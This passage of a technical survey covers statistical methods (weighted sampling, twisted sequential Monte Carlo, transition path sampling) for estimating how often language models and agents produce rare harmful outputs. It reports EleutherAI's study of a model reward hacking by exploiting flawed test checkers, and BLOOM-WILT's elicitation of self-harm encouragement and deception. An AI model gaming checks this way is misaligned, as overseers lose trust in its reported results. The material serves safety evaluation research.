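The table gives the number of samples GPT-2 needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The single-token rows are averages over ten events. The last column includes the time spent training the proposal.

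| Event | Rate | Naive samples | Weighted samples | Saving in samples | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87.3 million | 349 | 250,000× | 1,750× |
| One rare token in 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 84,000× | 949× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| The same words in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |
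| "the", "was", "people" in order | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | 113× | 0.42× |

Training a proposal for 10-token texts takes as long as drawing about 46,000 naive samples, so it isn't worthwhile for common events. The fourth row shows that the saving in samples is smaller when the same event can happen in many ways. The three words may appear in any order, so the proposal has to cover every order, and the saving falls to about a tenth of that in the third row.

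These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude. For a typical token among GPT-2's rarest, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples each were within a factor of about 15 of the true value, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. On Gemma-2 the errors were larger, and ten-token texts needed 1,445 samples instead of 349 to reach the standard in the table.

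Yang and colleagues also trained proposals of the same kind by changing only a steering vector. These proposals lost their advantage faster as the required accuracy rose, which suggests that changing the model's parameters gives better coverage. Yang and colleagues did not run Angell and colleagues' own method, because it needs examples that are nearly impossible to collect when the behaviour is this rare.

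The main obstacle to using this method on agents is finding a good surrogate. When the event is a rare token, the surrogate is almost the event itself, but nobody has an equally good one for "deletes data the user wanted". Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate for a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. The surrogate can include harmless commands, because those only waste samples. Leaving out routes to harm is worse, because a proposal trained to write delete commands would too rarely sample cases where the agent destroys the data another way, such as by overwriting a file or dropping a database table.

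A small experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this concern. They trained a proposal to write the token "connect", then used it to measure events that other tokens could also satisfy. The error grew as they added alternatives. It also grew when they required extra tokens alongside "connect", so an overly broad surrogate can increase error too.

### Borrowing the reasoning of a harmful copy

EleutherAI, a language-model research group, tried weighted sampling on a more realistic harm called *reward hacking*. This is when a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. The researchers wanted to detect this tendency during training, before it became common.

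They gave GPT-OSS-20b, a reasoning model, programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers and hints about the flaws. One checker skips all its tests if the code contains a certain string. They trained the model on one set of exploits and measured how often successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) used a different set. The model wrote one response per problem and used no tools, so the results are about single responses rather than agents.

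To make the proposal, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When this "donor" reasoned anyway, its reasoning often led towards an exploit but still resembled the original model's. The researchers put the first words of that reasoning at the start of the original model's reasoning and let that model continue. This is a form of switching, with the donor as the harmful model. The weight is the probability of the opening words, or *prefill*, under the original model divided by their probability under the donor.

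It is tempting to skip the donor's probability and simply multiply the chance of the prefill by the share of continuations that exploit the checker. For one particular prefill z, that product is

p(z) · P(exploit | z)

This is the probability that the model writes exactly z and then exploits the checker. It excludes exploits that begin with any other words, so it is a lower bound on the total rate. Adding the products for several different prefills of the same length gives a tighter lower bound.

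The average figures for the first checkpoint show how low such a bound can be. A five-word prefill from the donor had a typical log-probability of −15.8, or about 1.4 in 10 million, and 4.1% of continuations exploited the checker. The product is about 6 in a billion. With 100 words, the share of exploits rose to 18.6%, but the log-probability fell to −145.9, so the product was only about 10⁻⁶⁴. The longer prefill therefore gives a much weaker bound on how often exploits occur, even though it produces them more reliably.

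Dividing by the donor's probability corrects for this, because any particular 100-word text is improbable under the donor as well. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the total rate if the donor can produce every opening that the original model might use. In practice, the estimate was far too low at first. The table compares it with the rate from naive sampling.

| Checkpoint | Weighted estimate | Rate from naive sampling |
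|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At checkpoint 1, the estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The naive figure is based on only two exploits, but the resulting uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap. The later estimates above 1 cannot be probabilities, and they show how much a few large weights can distort the average. The method was most accurate once exploits were common enough to count directly.

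EleutherAI found a likely cause by reading the exploits from naive sampling. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of them followed reasoning with no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. In these cases, the model seemed to be attempting the problem honestly and writing code that happened to trigger the flaw. The donor's reasoning was usually aimed at exploiting the checker from the start, so its prefills covered deliberate exploits and missed the accidental ones that made up the majority early in training.

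The weighted estimate therefore came closer to measuring deliberate exploitation, which may be what a developer most wants to track. Its trend over early checkpoints correctly separated the six cases where exploits later became common from the ten where they did not. Prefills written by Claude, a model from another family, did no better than chance. However, eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated or differently harmful data, and EleutherAI says telling the two groups apart was much easier than predicting reward hacking in a real training run.

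### Tilting token probabilities to get examples

In *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), Skapars and Manino argue that a realistic example of a failure is more useful to developers than the failure's probability, because they can study the example and train against it. Their method builds on BLOOM, an auditing tool by Gupta and colleagues (2025). Given a short description of a behaviour, BLOOM's auditor model invents scenarios, plays the user in a conversation with the target model, and scores the transcript from 0 to 10 for that behaviour.

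Skapars and Manino add two things. The auditor revises its strategy after seeing how earlier conversations scored, and a technique called LogitTilt changes how the target model's replies are sampled. At each token, the software runs the target model twice, once normally and once with a system prompt s and a short opening phrase π that encourage the behaviour. It then samples from

q(token) ∝ p(token | x) · p(token | s, x, π)^β

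where x is the conversation and the reply so far, and β sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose the target model would begin a reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Well" 9% and "Sure" 1%, while the prompted version would use them 5%, 15% and 80% of the time. With β at 1, the tilted probabilities are 68%, 20% and 12%. "Sure" is now twelve times as likely, but "Sorry" remains the favourite because the target model strongly prefers it.

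A "naturalness floor" also bans any token whose normal probability is below a chosen limit. If the floor were 2%, the software could never choose "Sure".

The experiments covered four models of roughly 3 to 4.5 billion parameters and eight behaviours, including dangerous medical advice and strategic deception. Each conversation lasted three turns, and the models had no tools. The full method scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. When the behaviour was encouraging self-harm and the model was Qwen3.5-4B, the full method's average score was 100% of the maximum, compared with 51% for a version of BLOOM that keeps the best of eight attempts.

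These percentages are average judge scores for one selected transcript per scenario, not rates of harm, and Skapars and Manino do not weight the transcripts to represent the target model. They report the probability the target assigns to each token and keep the average at least as high as BLOOM's. This helps to exclude bizarre wording, but a reply can have a high average and still contain the one unlikely token that makes it harmful. If 299 tokens have a probability of 60% each and one has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the average is still 59.8%. The floor on token probability would exclude that token, but it would allow five tokens with a probability of 1 in 10 each, which together are just as improbable.

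LogitTilt needs only the model's next-token probabilities, whereas steering needs access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues name proposals that need only these probabilities as a goal for future research. LogitTilt could also in principle produce rates, because the software knows both p and q for every token it samples. But the naturalness floor breaks the support condition. Even if only 1% of the tokens the target model normally writes were below the floor, about 95% of its 300-token replies would contain at least one of them, and the weighted estimate would omit all the harm in those replies. To estimate a rate, a tester would have to remove the floor, accept less even weights, and fix the auditor's strategy before drawing the samples. The result would still describe conversations with that auditor, whose messages aim to bring out the behaviour.

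## Can harmful rollouts be sampled directly with a learned guide or by regenerating parts?

A tester who samples from a more harmful model can correct each rollout only after it has ended, and by then a few weights may dominate the estimate. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Golowich and colleagues analysed, can correct rollouts during generation by reweighting and resampling the prefixes as they grow.

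*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of sequential Monte Carlo for language models that learns its guide. The guide, called a *twist function*, is an estimate ψ̂ of the prefix value ψ. The algorithm starts with K copies of the prompt and repeats three operations.

1. Extend every prefix by one token, drawn from a proposal q.
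2. Give each prefix the weight

w = [ p(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix) ] · [ ψ̂(prefix + token) / ψ̂(prefix) ]

3. Draw K new prefixes from the old ones with replacement, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight. The new prefixes start the next round with equal weights.

The first fraction corrects for sampling from a proposal. The second is above one if the new token raised the twist's estimate of the chance of harm. After the last token, the judge's verdict (1 for a hit, 0 otherwise) replaces the ψ̂ in the numerator. For the bare prompt, ψ̂ is 1. The tester estimates the rate by averaging the weights in each round and multiplying the averages.

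Suppose four prefixes have weights of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after one round. Their average is 1.5, so the tester multiplies her running estimate by 1.5. The redraw then gives the first prefix 2.7 copies on average, the second 0.7 and the other two 0.3 each.

A bad twist doesn't bias this estimate. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on rare events in physical simulations, explains that each twist value along a path appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. The twist must be above zero wherever harm is possible, because a prefix with a twist of zero never survives a redraw. A bad twist can still make the estimate very noisy. Unless K is large, the hits that remain at the end follow the tail distribution only approximately.

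### Steering each token

The simplest proposal is the target model itself, in which case the twist only affects which prefixes the algorithm copies. Zhao and colleagues found that this can work but may take many prefixes. They prove that the proposal with the least variable weights in a single step is

q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · ψ̂(prefix + token) / Σᵥ p(v | prefix) · ψ̂(prefix + v)

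where the sum runs over every possible next token v. This is the ideal guide's formula with an estimate in place of the exact value. The weight becomes

w = Σᵥ p(v | prefix) · ψ̂(prefix + v) / ψ̂(prefix)

which doesn't depend on the token drawn. If the twist is perfect, the two halves of this fraction are equal after the first round and every weight is one.

The half-written response from earlier has a 1% chance of ending in harm. The model writes "Sure" next 5% of the time, which raises the chance to 10%, while the other tokens lower it to 0.53% on average. Suppose the twist wrongly puts the value after "Sure" at 20% and is otherwise correct. The sampler then writes "Sure" two-thirds of the time instead of half the time, and every prefix gets a weight of 1.5. In the next round, the twist's values for the "Sure" responses correctly average 10%, half the earlier estimate, so the weights of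 these responses average 0.5. This gives the "Sure" responses the same total weight as the others, which is correct.

In an agent's rollout, the twist can steer only the tokens that the model writes. The environment determines the probability of each tool result, so the twist can only adjust the rollout's weight after the result arrives. Zhao and colleagues sampled undesirable texts from a pretrained model, generated reviews with a chosen sentiment and filled gaps in text, but did not use agents.

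They also proposed a way to check how well a sampler represents its target, which requires one genuine hit drawn from the tail distribution. The tester runs the sampler twice, once normally and once with the hit included. The logarithm of the first run's unbiased estimate is, on average, no higher than the logarithm of the true rate, and the logarithm of the second run's estimate is, on average, no lower. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on how far the sampler's distribution is from the tail distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The check can expose a sampler that misses some kinds of harm.

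Results on rare events have been poor so far. Liu and colleagues tried twisted sequential Monte Carlo on a TinyStories prompt about two friends, Ben and Tom, for which naive sampling gave a rate of 9.1 toxic stories per 100,000. The twisted estimates averaged 15.4 per 100,000, with a standard deviation between runs of 52.3. If these runs had the same budget as those on the other story prompts (14,336 samples, including training), naive sampling would have had a standard deviation of only about 8, making the twisted sampler roughly forty times less efficient at estimating the rate. The twisted sampler was better at finding examples, with toxic stories in 92.5% of runs compared with an expected 73% for naive sampling.

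Yang and colleagues tested a version that looks ahead instead of learning a twist. It averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of naive sampling on ten rare-token events with rates between one in a billion and one in a million.

### Learning the twist when hits are missing

Zhao and colleagues train the twist ψ̂ contrastively, raising it on prefixes of texts drawn from the target distribution and lowering it on prefixes that the current twist favours too much. The raising step needs hits, as does training other predictors of the prefix value. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a training set of 10,240 naive samples has a 90% chance of containing none.

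A sampler can generate its own training examples, since a better twist produces more hits, which in turn improve the twist. But there is nothing to learn from until the sampler finds its first hit, and if the early hits are all of one kind, the twist will steer later samples towards that kind. Xun and colleagues found that training methods, including contrastive twist learning, mostly failed on the rarest behaviours in their benchmark because they produced few hits to learn from.

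*Foresight* deals with the same circular problem in simulations of reversible processes, such as moving molecules. A researcher can start such a simulation at the rare event, let it run until it returns to an ordinary state, and read the path in reverse. This does not work for a language model, which has no procedure for writing the beginning of a text that ends in a given harmful act.

Another solution is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score, much as Iterative Unalignment does with its surrogate. The twist can then learn before any toxic story has been sampled. However, a sampler that weights texts by a classifier's probability of toxicity no longer samples from the tail distribution of the original event, because it includes many harmless texts to which the classifier gives a small probability.

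*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Zixuan Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, August 2026) trains its learned guide, called a twist, towards samples with progressively higher classifier scores, as Xun and colleagues describe it. Its levels resemble those of multilevel splitting, but each level trains the guide instead of selecting prefixes to copy.

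Suppose a story's toxicity is scored from 0 to 5, and only a tenth of the stories that reach one score reach the next. To find stories that score 5, a tester first draws 1,000 ordinary stories and trains the twist on the 100 or so that score at least 1. If the twist works, most of the next 1,000 stories score at least 1, and about a tenth of them score at least 2. After five such rounds, she has about 100 stories that score 5 from 5,000 samples, whereas naive sampling would need about 10 million.

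The risk is that each round trains only on samples from the previous round. If the classifier reads unfinished text, few stories that turn toxic late may remain in the samples used to train the final twist. The final estimate is still unbiased if it uses fresh samples and a fixed twist, but these stories will then have large weights, as they probably did when Weighted Ensemble used only the judge's score.

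Xun and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it needs continuous scores, and their benchmark gives methods only yes-or-no labels. They also note that Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng judged their sampler mainly by the error in its probability estimate. An accurate estimate for one definition of harm doesn't show that the samples contain the different kinds of harm in the right proportions.

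### Regenerating the end of a rollout

*Transition path sampling* needs no trained guide. Chemists and physicists developed it to study the rare paths by which molecules change from one state to another. Dorman and colleagues adapted it to language models and applied it to single responses. Their version starts with one complete text y and repeats the following steps.

1. Choose a cut point in the text at random, with every position equally likely.
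2. Keep everything before the cut and let the target model write a new ending, which gives a new text y′.
3. Replace y with y′ with probability

A = min( 1, e^(b[φ(y′) − φ(y)]) · L(y)/L(y′) )

and otherwise keep y and count it again.

Here φ is a score for the text, such as its toxicity, b is the strength of the bias towards high scores, and L is the length. The length factor corrects for the fact that a longer text has more possible cut points, so the algorithm chooses any particular one less often. If b is 0.5, a new ending that lowers the score by 2 without changing the length has a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of being accepted. An ending of the same length that raises the score always replaces the old one.

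After enough steps, the texts follow the tilted distribution

p_b(y) = p(y) · e^(bφ(y)) / Z_b

where Z_b makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule for accepting a text contains no token probabilities, because the target model writes each new ending with the probability p already gives it, and these terms cancel. An outside tester can therefore use the method on a commercial model, as long as she can make the model continue a prefix of her choice. The environment's probabilities cancel in the same way, so the method would also be valid for an agent that she can restart from saved states.

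If φ is the judge's verdict and b is very large, then once the current text is a hit, the sampler accepts a new ending only if it is also a hit, and the length factor still applies. A tester who has one harmful rollout can use this to produce more, and in the long run they follow the tail distribution. But she still doesn't know the rate, because sampling only among hits doesn't measure how likely they are relative to harmless rollouts.

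A moderate bias provides that connection. In the toxicity example, where each score is a tenth as common as the one below it, setting b to 2.3 makes a text ten times more likely for each point it scores. The tilted distribution then contains every score equally often, so 600 texts include about 100 at each score from 0 to 5. To undo the tilt, the tester divides the count at each score by 10 for every point, which gives 100, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Score 5 accounts for 0.001 out of a total of about 111, or 9 in a million, which matches its true frequency.

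Real scores seldom fall off so regularly, and a bias strong enough to reach the rarest texts may leave no ordinary ones. Dorman and colleagues therefore run the method at several strengths b₁, b₂, … and combine all the samples with a method from chemistry called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). Each text gets the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σₖ αₖ · e^(bₖφ(y)) / Zₖ

where αₖ is the share of all samples that come from strength bₖ. The tester doesn't know the constants Zₖ, but each one is the average of e^(bₖφ) under the target model, which she can estimate with the same weights. MBAR solves these equations together until the constants and the weights agree. This works if neighbouring strengths produce overlapping scores, so that the samples link the ordinary texts to the rare ones.

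### How accurate are the combined estimates?

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter story writer, with 100-token continuations of an opening about a rhinoceros. One of their scores was the log-probability of the text. The other was the automated readability index, a measure of how difficult a text is to read:

4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43

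A score of 14 corresponds to the reading level of a university student, which is a failure for a model meant to write for small children.

For each score, they biased the sampling in both directions, using ten strengths per direction and 40,000 steps per strength in each of several parallel chains. Each chain began with a weak bias and increased it in stages. New endings averaged 50 tokens, so the whole procedure generated about 400 million tokens, close to the number generated for the 4.2 million naive samples used for comparison. Many of the extreme scores never appeared in the naive samples, but the combined estimate covered them and reached probability densities several orders of magnitude lower.

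Dorman and colleagues checked its accuracy in three ways. First, they dropped the first tenth of the steps at each strength and discarded every strength at which the parallel chains disagreed, meaning that the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, was 1.1 or higher. Second, they recalculated the estimate 100 times from chains drawn at random with replacement to get 96% confidence intervals. In the tails, these were much narrower relative to the estimate than the intervals from naive sampling. Third, they compared the full result with one from chains half as long. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that the tail estimates are likely to have the right order of magnitude, and that longer chains would improve them more than additional chains would.

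In slides for a talk in July 2026, Dorman and colleagues claim a 10⁸-fold improvement over naive sampling. Direct comparison can't confirm this figure, because 4.2 million naive samples contain nothing in the far tail. The checks above support a large gain on these two scores for a very small model, but provide no evidence about yes-or-no harms. For properties that are nearly always zero, Dorman and colleagues recommend first building a substitute score that varies smoothly.

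### Why the chain can get stuck

Each text in a chain is a revision of the one before, so a long chain can contain thousands of nearly identical hits. Dorman and colleagues had this problem with unusually difficult passages to which the model also gave high probability. These included the texts that repeat a syllable, which have very high readability scores because their words are enormous. With b at 0.5, a chain at a score of 30 would accept an ordinary ending with a score of 5 about four times in a million. They therefore capped the score at 15, which in this example would raise the chance to about seven in a thousand.

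A cap doesn't help if different kinds of harm need different openings. In the disk-tidying example, 60% of harmful rollouts come from misread paths, 30% from out-of-date listings and 10% from skipped instructions. Suppose a rollout has 50 steps, the first step determines which fault can occur, and the chain accepts only hits. Only one cut in 50 replaces the first step, and a rollout regenerated from there is harmful once in 100,000 tries. The chain therefore gets a new opening about once in five million attempts. Cuts near the end succeed much more often, so in the meantime the tester collects many versions of the same accident.

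Ten chains with independent starting points would show more variety, but there is still a 35% chance that none starts at a skipped instruction. If the tester took her starting points from a search for failures, the proportions of different faults among them would reflect the search. Comparing the chains' harm scores may not reveal the problem, because chains stuck at different faults can have identical scores.

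Raising the bias gradually helps, since a chain with a weak bias can still change its opening freely. Dorman and colleagues also suggest two methods that they did not try. The first is parallel tempering, which runs chains at several bias strengths at once and lets them swap texts, so a stuck text can move to a weakly biased chain, change there and return. The second is infilling, in which a model rewrites the middle of a text and leaves both ends in place.

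For an agent, a chain could take too long to run. Naive rollouts can all run at once, but each step of a chain can start only after the previous one finishes. If a full rollout takes ten minutes and generating a new ending takes five on average, 40,000 steps at one strength take 139 days, and a chain that runs that many steps at each of ten strengths takes nearly four years.

### Weighting whole steps of an agent

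Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply sequential Monte Carlo to agents that use tools, with the aim of making them succeed more often. Several copies of the agent work on the same task in parallel. After each complete step, such as an action and the environment's response, the system updates the weight of each copy:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ · exp( V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) + r(sₜ₋₁)/β )

Here sₜ is the state after step t, r is the reward the environment gives, and V is a learned estimate of how much reward the agent can still get. e^V serves as the twist. At selected steps the system resamples the copies in proportion to their weights, then resets the weights to be equal. All actions come from the unaltered agent, so the formula needs no token probabilities and the method works with commercial models.

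Hwang and colleagues tested it on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game based on Minecraft. They report that it consistently did better than methods that only change the prompt. With enough parallel runs, it also did better than GRPO, a training method that changes the model's parameters.

A tester could measure harm with the same loop by making the reward 1 for a harmful rollout and 0 for any other. The method would then sample from the tilted distribution of transition path sampling, with 1/β as the bias strength. The constant of that distribution is

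Z = 1 + p · (e^(1/β) − 1)

so an estimate of Z gives the rate p. The tester would get it by multiplying average weights, as in twisted sequential Monte Carlo. She would also have to keep all the final rollouts with their weights, whereas Hwang and colleagues keep only the best one.

The bias would have to be far stronger than in ordinary use. Setting β to 1 makes harmful rollouts only 2.7 times as common, which raises a rate of 1 in 100,000 to 2.7 in 100,000. For about half of the rollouts to be harmful, e^(1/β) has to be about 100,000.

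At that strength, Hwang and colleagues' method of training V no longer works. The correct V is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, but they train V to predict the plain average of future reward, which is simpler and did well in their tests. For a yes-or-no harm, the plain average is the prefix value ψ. The table compares the correct e^V with the value the tester would get by scaling the plain average to the same bias strength.

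| Prefix value | Correct e^V | e^V from the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 1.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,001 | 1.12 |
| 1 (harm is certain) | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The second prefix is a hundred times as dangerous as the first. With the correct V, it gets 91 times as many copies on average, but with the plain average it gets only 12% more, so the redraws would hardly favour dangerous prefixes until harm was almost certain. The tester could fix this by training a model to predict ψ and calculating V from that prediction as log(1 + ψ(e^(1/β) − 1)).

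The tester would still need harmful rollouts to train that model. Hwang and colleagues train V on the agent's own runs, which suits tasks that the agent sometimes completes, but if none of the runs were harmful, the model would learn to predict zero everywhere. She could start with a more common event that can lead to the harm, such as any command that deletes a file, and train the model on rarer events in later rounds. This would combine the agent-level loop with the adaptive multilevel method, but she would first have to know which events lead to the harm.

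## When do the retained rollouts fail to represent the tail?

Several hundred harmful rollouts can be a poor sample of the tail distribution. A few of them may carry almost all the weight, most may descend from a few early prefixes, or a whole route to harm may be missing. Even a provably unbiased method can produce a poor sample in a single run, and a tester may run it only once.

### A few rollouts with most of the weight

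The effective sample size, ESS = (Σw)²/Σw², falls as the weights become more uneven. Ten rollouts with equal weights have an ESS of 10, but if one has a weight of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the ESS is 1.2. Statisticians call this *weight degeneracy*. A tester estimating the rate of harm should compute the ESS from the hits alone. If hits are rare and independent of one another, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√ESS. With equal weights, this is the earlier rule for naive sampling.

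Long rollouts from a proposal are especially prone to weight degeneracy, because each weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the logarithm of each factor has a variance of 0.01, so that the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. If the factors are independent, the log-weight of a rollout with L tokens is roughly normal with variance v = 0.01L. For normal log-weights with mean m, the average weight is e^(m + v/2) and the average squared weight is e^(2m + 2v). In a large sample, the effective share is therefore

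ESS/N ≈ e^(2m + v) / e^(2m + 2v) = e^(−v)

| Tokens in the rollout | Effective share of the sample | Rollouts needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 270 |
| 300 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 2.2 million |

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, if the factors are independent and follow the same distribution, the average squared weight after T steps is the one-step average raised to the power T. In the example, one step contributes a factor of 1.01, but a thousand steps multiply to about 22,000. Real factors aren't independent, and using the proposal for only the opening words and the target model for the rest avoids most of this growth.

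A small sample can hide the problem. At 1,000 tokens, about one rollout in 1,300 belongs to the group that carries half of the total weight, so a sample of 500 has a 68% chance of containing none of that group. The large-sample formula gives those 500 rollouts an effective sample size of 0.02, but a tester who applies the definition to the sampled weights can never get less than 1.

She could cap the largest weights. Chen and colleagues note that this kind of truncation reduces variance but adds bias. Capping every weight at 100 times the average raises the effective share in the 1,000-token example from 0.005% to about 1.4%. It also removes 43% of the total weight, so the estimated rate would be 43% too low on average if the hits' weights have the same distribution as the other rollouts' weights.

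Rescaling the scores behind the weights has a similar drawback. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) copy partial solutions in which the model seems confident, to get better answers. They warn that one partial solution can dominate the set, so they subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation before calculating weights. This is fine for finding one good answer, but a weight that depends on the scores of other prefixes no longer represents a share of the target model's probability, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

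Sequential Monte Carlo evens out the weights during generation, but every redraw loses some prefixes, so it makes sense to redraw only when necessary. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to improve models' answers to reasoning problems. It checks the effective sample size at regular intervals and redraws when that size falls below half the number of prefixes. Between redraws, however, the model keeps extending prefixes that contribute almost nothing.

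Using this trigger would be a mistake in the Weighted Ensemble method, which makes weights uneven on purpose. In the earlier example with ten prefixes, the redraw lowered the variance of the estimate by 39% but also lowered the effective sample size of the whole set from 10 to 7.4.

### Many rollouts with few ancestors

Redrawing can fix the weights and still leave a poor sample. If a tester draws 1,000 new prefixes at random, with replacement, from 1,000 old ones of equal weight, each old prefix has a 37% chance of getting no copies. Further rounds remove more of the original lines. The number of copies of each prefix is approximately Poisson with mean 1, and a line survives if at least one copy has surviving descendants. If s is the share of lines that survive a given number of rounds, the share that survive one more is

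s(next) = 1 − e^(−s)

Starting from s = 1, this gives 63% after one round, 47% after two, 27% after five, 16% after ten and about 2% after a hundred. Unequal weights speed up the loss. *Lineage collapse* is the state in which most rollouts share a few early ancestors.

Published tests of the Weighted Ensemble method have barely exposed it to this problem. In the TinyStories experiments, Liu and colleagues generated 20 tokens per story and redrew every four tokens, for a total of four redraws. An agent's rollout could easily include a hundred tool calls. If the tester redrew at random after each call, about 19 of her 1,000 original prefixes would still have descendants at the end.

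Hits with a common ancestor are not independent evidence, because they share everything that happened before they separated. In the disk-tidying example, one harmful rollout in ten comes from a skipped instruction. Suppose the early part of a rollout determines which fault occurs, and a tester's 100 hits descend from four early prefixes. Even if those prefixes are a fair draw from the tail distribution, there is a 66% chance that none of the hits involves a skipped instruction. With 100 independent hits, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000.

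The effective sample size can be high even when all the retained rollouts share one prefix. A hundred equally weighted copies of a single prefix, for example, give the maximum value of 100. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore count how many of the original prefixes still have descendants and how many of the finished texts are distinct.

Systematic resampling loses fewer lineages than independent draws do. It lays the weights end to end and selects prefixes at N evenly spaced points, all shifted by the same random amount. A prefix with an expected three copies gets exactly three, and one with an expected quarter of a copy gets one copy a quarter of the time. If all the weights are equal, every prefix survives. The extra computation is negligible, but the draws are not independent, so the variance formula of Liu and colleagues doesn't apply directly.

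*Chopthin*, a method by Gandy and Lau (2016) that Ahmadi and colleagues applied to language models, leaves the weights somewhat uneven to keep more lines. The user chooses η, the largest ratio allowed between any two weights, and the method calculates a threshold, *a*.

- A prefix with a weight w below a survives with probability w/a, and its weight then becomes a.
- A prefix with a weight between a and ηa/2 stays as it is.
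- A heavier prefix splits into copies of equal weight.

The threshold is set so that the expected number of prefixes stays at N. On average, the descendants of each prefix have the same total weight as the prefix had, so the redraw doesn't bias the estimate. Ahmadi and colleagues set η to 5.83, which guarantees an effective sample size of at least about half of N when N is large, and at least 13.2 for the 32 prefixes in their experiments.

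The table compares the methods on five prefixes and gives each prefix's chance of surviving one redraw. When η is 5.83, the threshold a is 0.114.

| Weight of the prefix | Independent draws | Systematic resampling | Chopthin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.10 (two prefixes) | 41% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 25% | 44% |
| Average number of different prefixes left | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

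Ahmadi and colleagues compared chopthin with equal-weight resampling on three models and five sets of reasoning problems. In 13 of the 15 combinations, chopthin produced at least one correct final text for more of the problems. This suggests that the extra lines lead to different endings, though the experiments tested for correct answers, not harm.

The drawback is that light prefixes take places that would have gone to copies of heavier ones, and the hits end up with unequal weights. A tester also can't apply chopthin to a whole Weighted Ensemble set, because the promising prefixes may weigh thousands of times less than the ordinary ones. Enforcing a maximum weight ratio of 5.83 would eliminate most of the promising ones. She could use chopthin inside each bin instead.

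Copies also become more varied if the tester regenerates part of each one. She cuts a copied prefix at a random point and has the target model rewrite the rest up to the same checkpoint. If the new version falls in the same bin, she keeps it; otherwise she keeps the old one. For prefixes of equal length, this preserves the correct distribution within the bin. If one new version in ten stays in the bin, replacing 900 copies takes about 9,000 attempts, and with an agent each attempt also requires restoring the environment. New versions that change the opening rarely stay in a rare bin, so most of the new variety is in later steps.

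Finally, the tester can give each prefix at the first checkpoint its own label and count how many different labels appear among the hits. She should also report the largest share of the hits' total weight that belongs to a single label. This takes almost no extra work and exposes lineage collapse. But rollouts with different ancestors can make the same mistake, and the count misses any kind of harm that produced no hits.

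### A missing route to harm

A new hypothetical version of the disk-tidying agent illustrates the most serious failure. This agent deletes the wrong files in two ways.

- One prefix in 100 contains a misread path, and 1% of these prefixes end in a deletion. The progress score recognises misread paths.
- One prefix in 1,000 relies on an out-of-date file listing, and 90% of these end in a deletion. The progress score gives no sign of it.

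The true rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.001, and nine-tenths of the harm comes from out-of-date listings.

A tester starts 1,000 prefixes and sorts them into two bins. About ten go into the bin for misread paths, with a total weight of 0.01. The other 990 or so go into the ordinary bin, which contains on average one prefix with an out-of-date listing. She then draws 500 copies for each bin and runs them all to the end.

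The bin for misread paths produces about five deletions. Each carries a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, so together they add 0.0001 to the estimate. An out-of-date listing contributes only if such a prefix appears among the first 1,000, gets into the 500 copies from the ordinary bin and then leads to a deletion. The number of these prefixes is approximately Poisson with mean 1. Each has on average 500/990 copies after the redraw, and each copy has a 90% chance of a deletion, so the chance that a given prefix produces no hit is about e^(−0.9 × 500/990), or 0.635. The chance that the whole run produces none is

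e^(−(1 − 0.635)) ≈ 0.69

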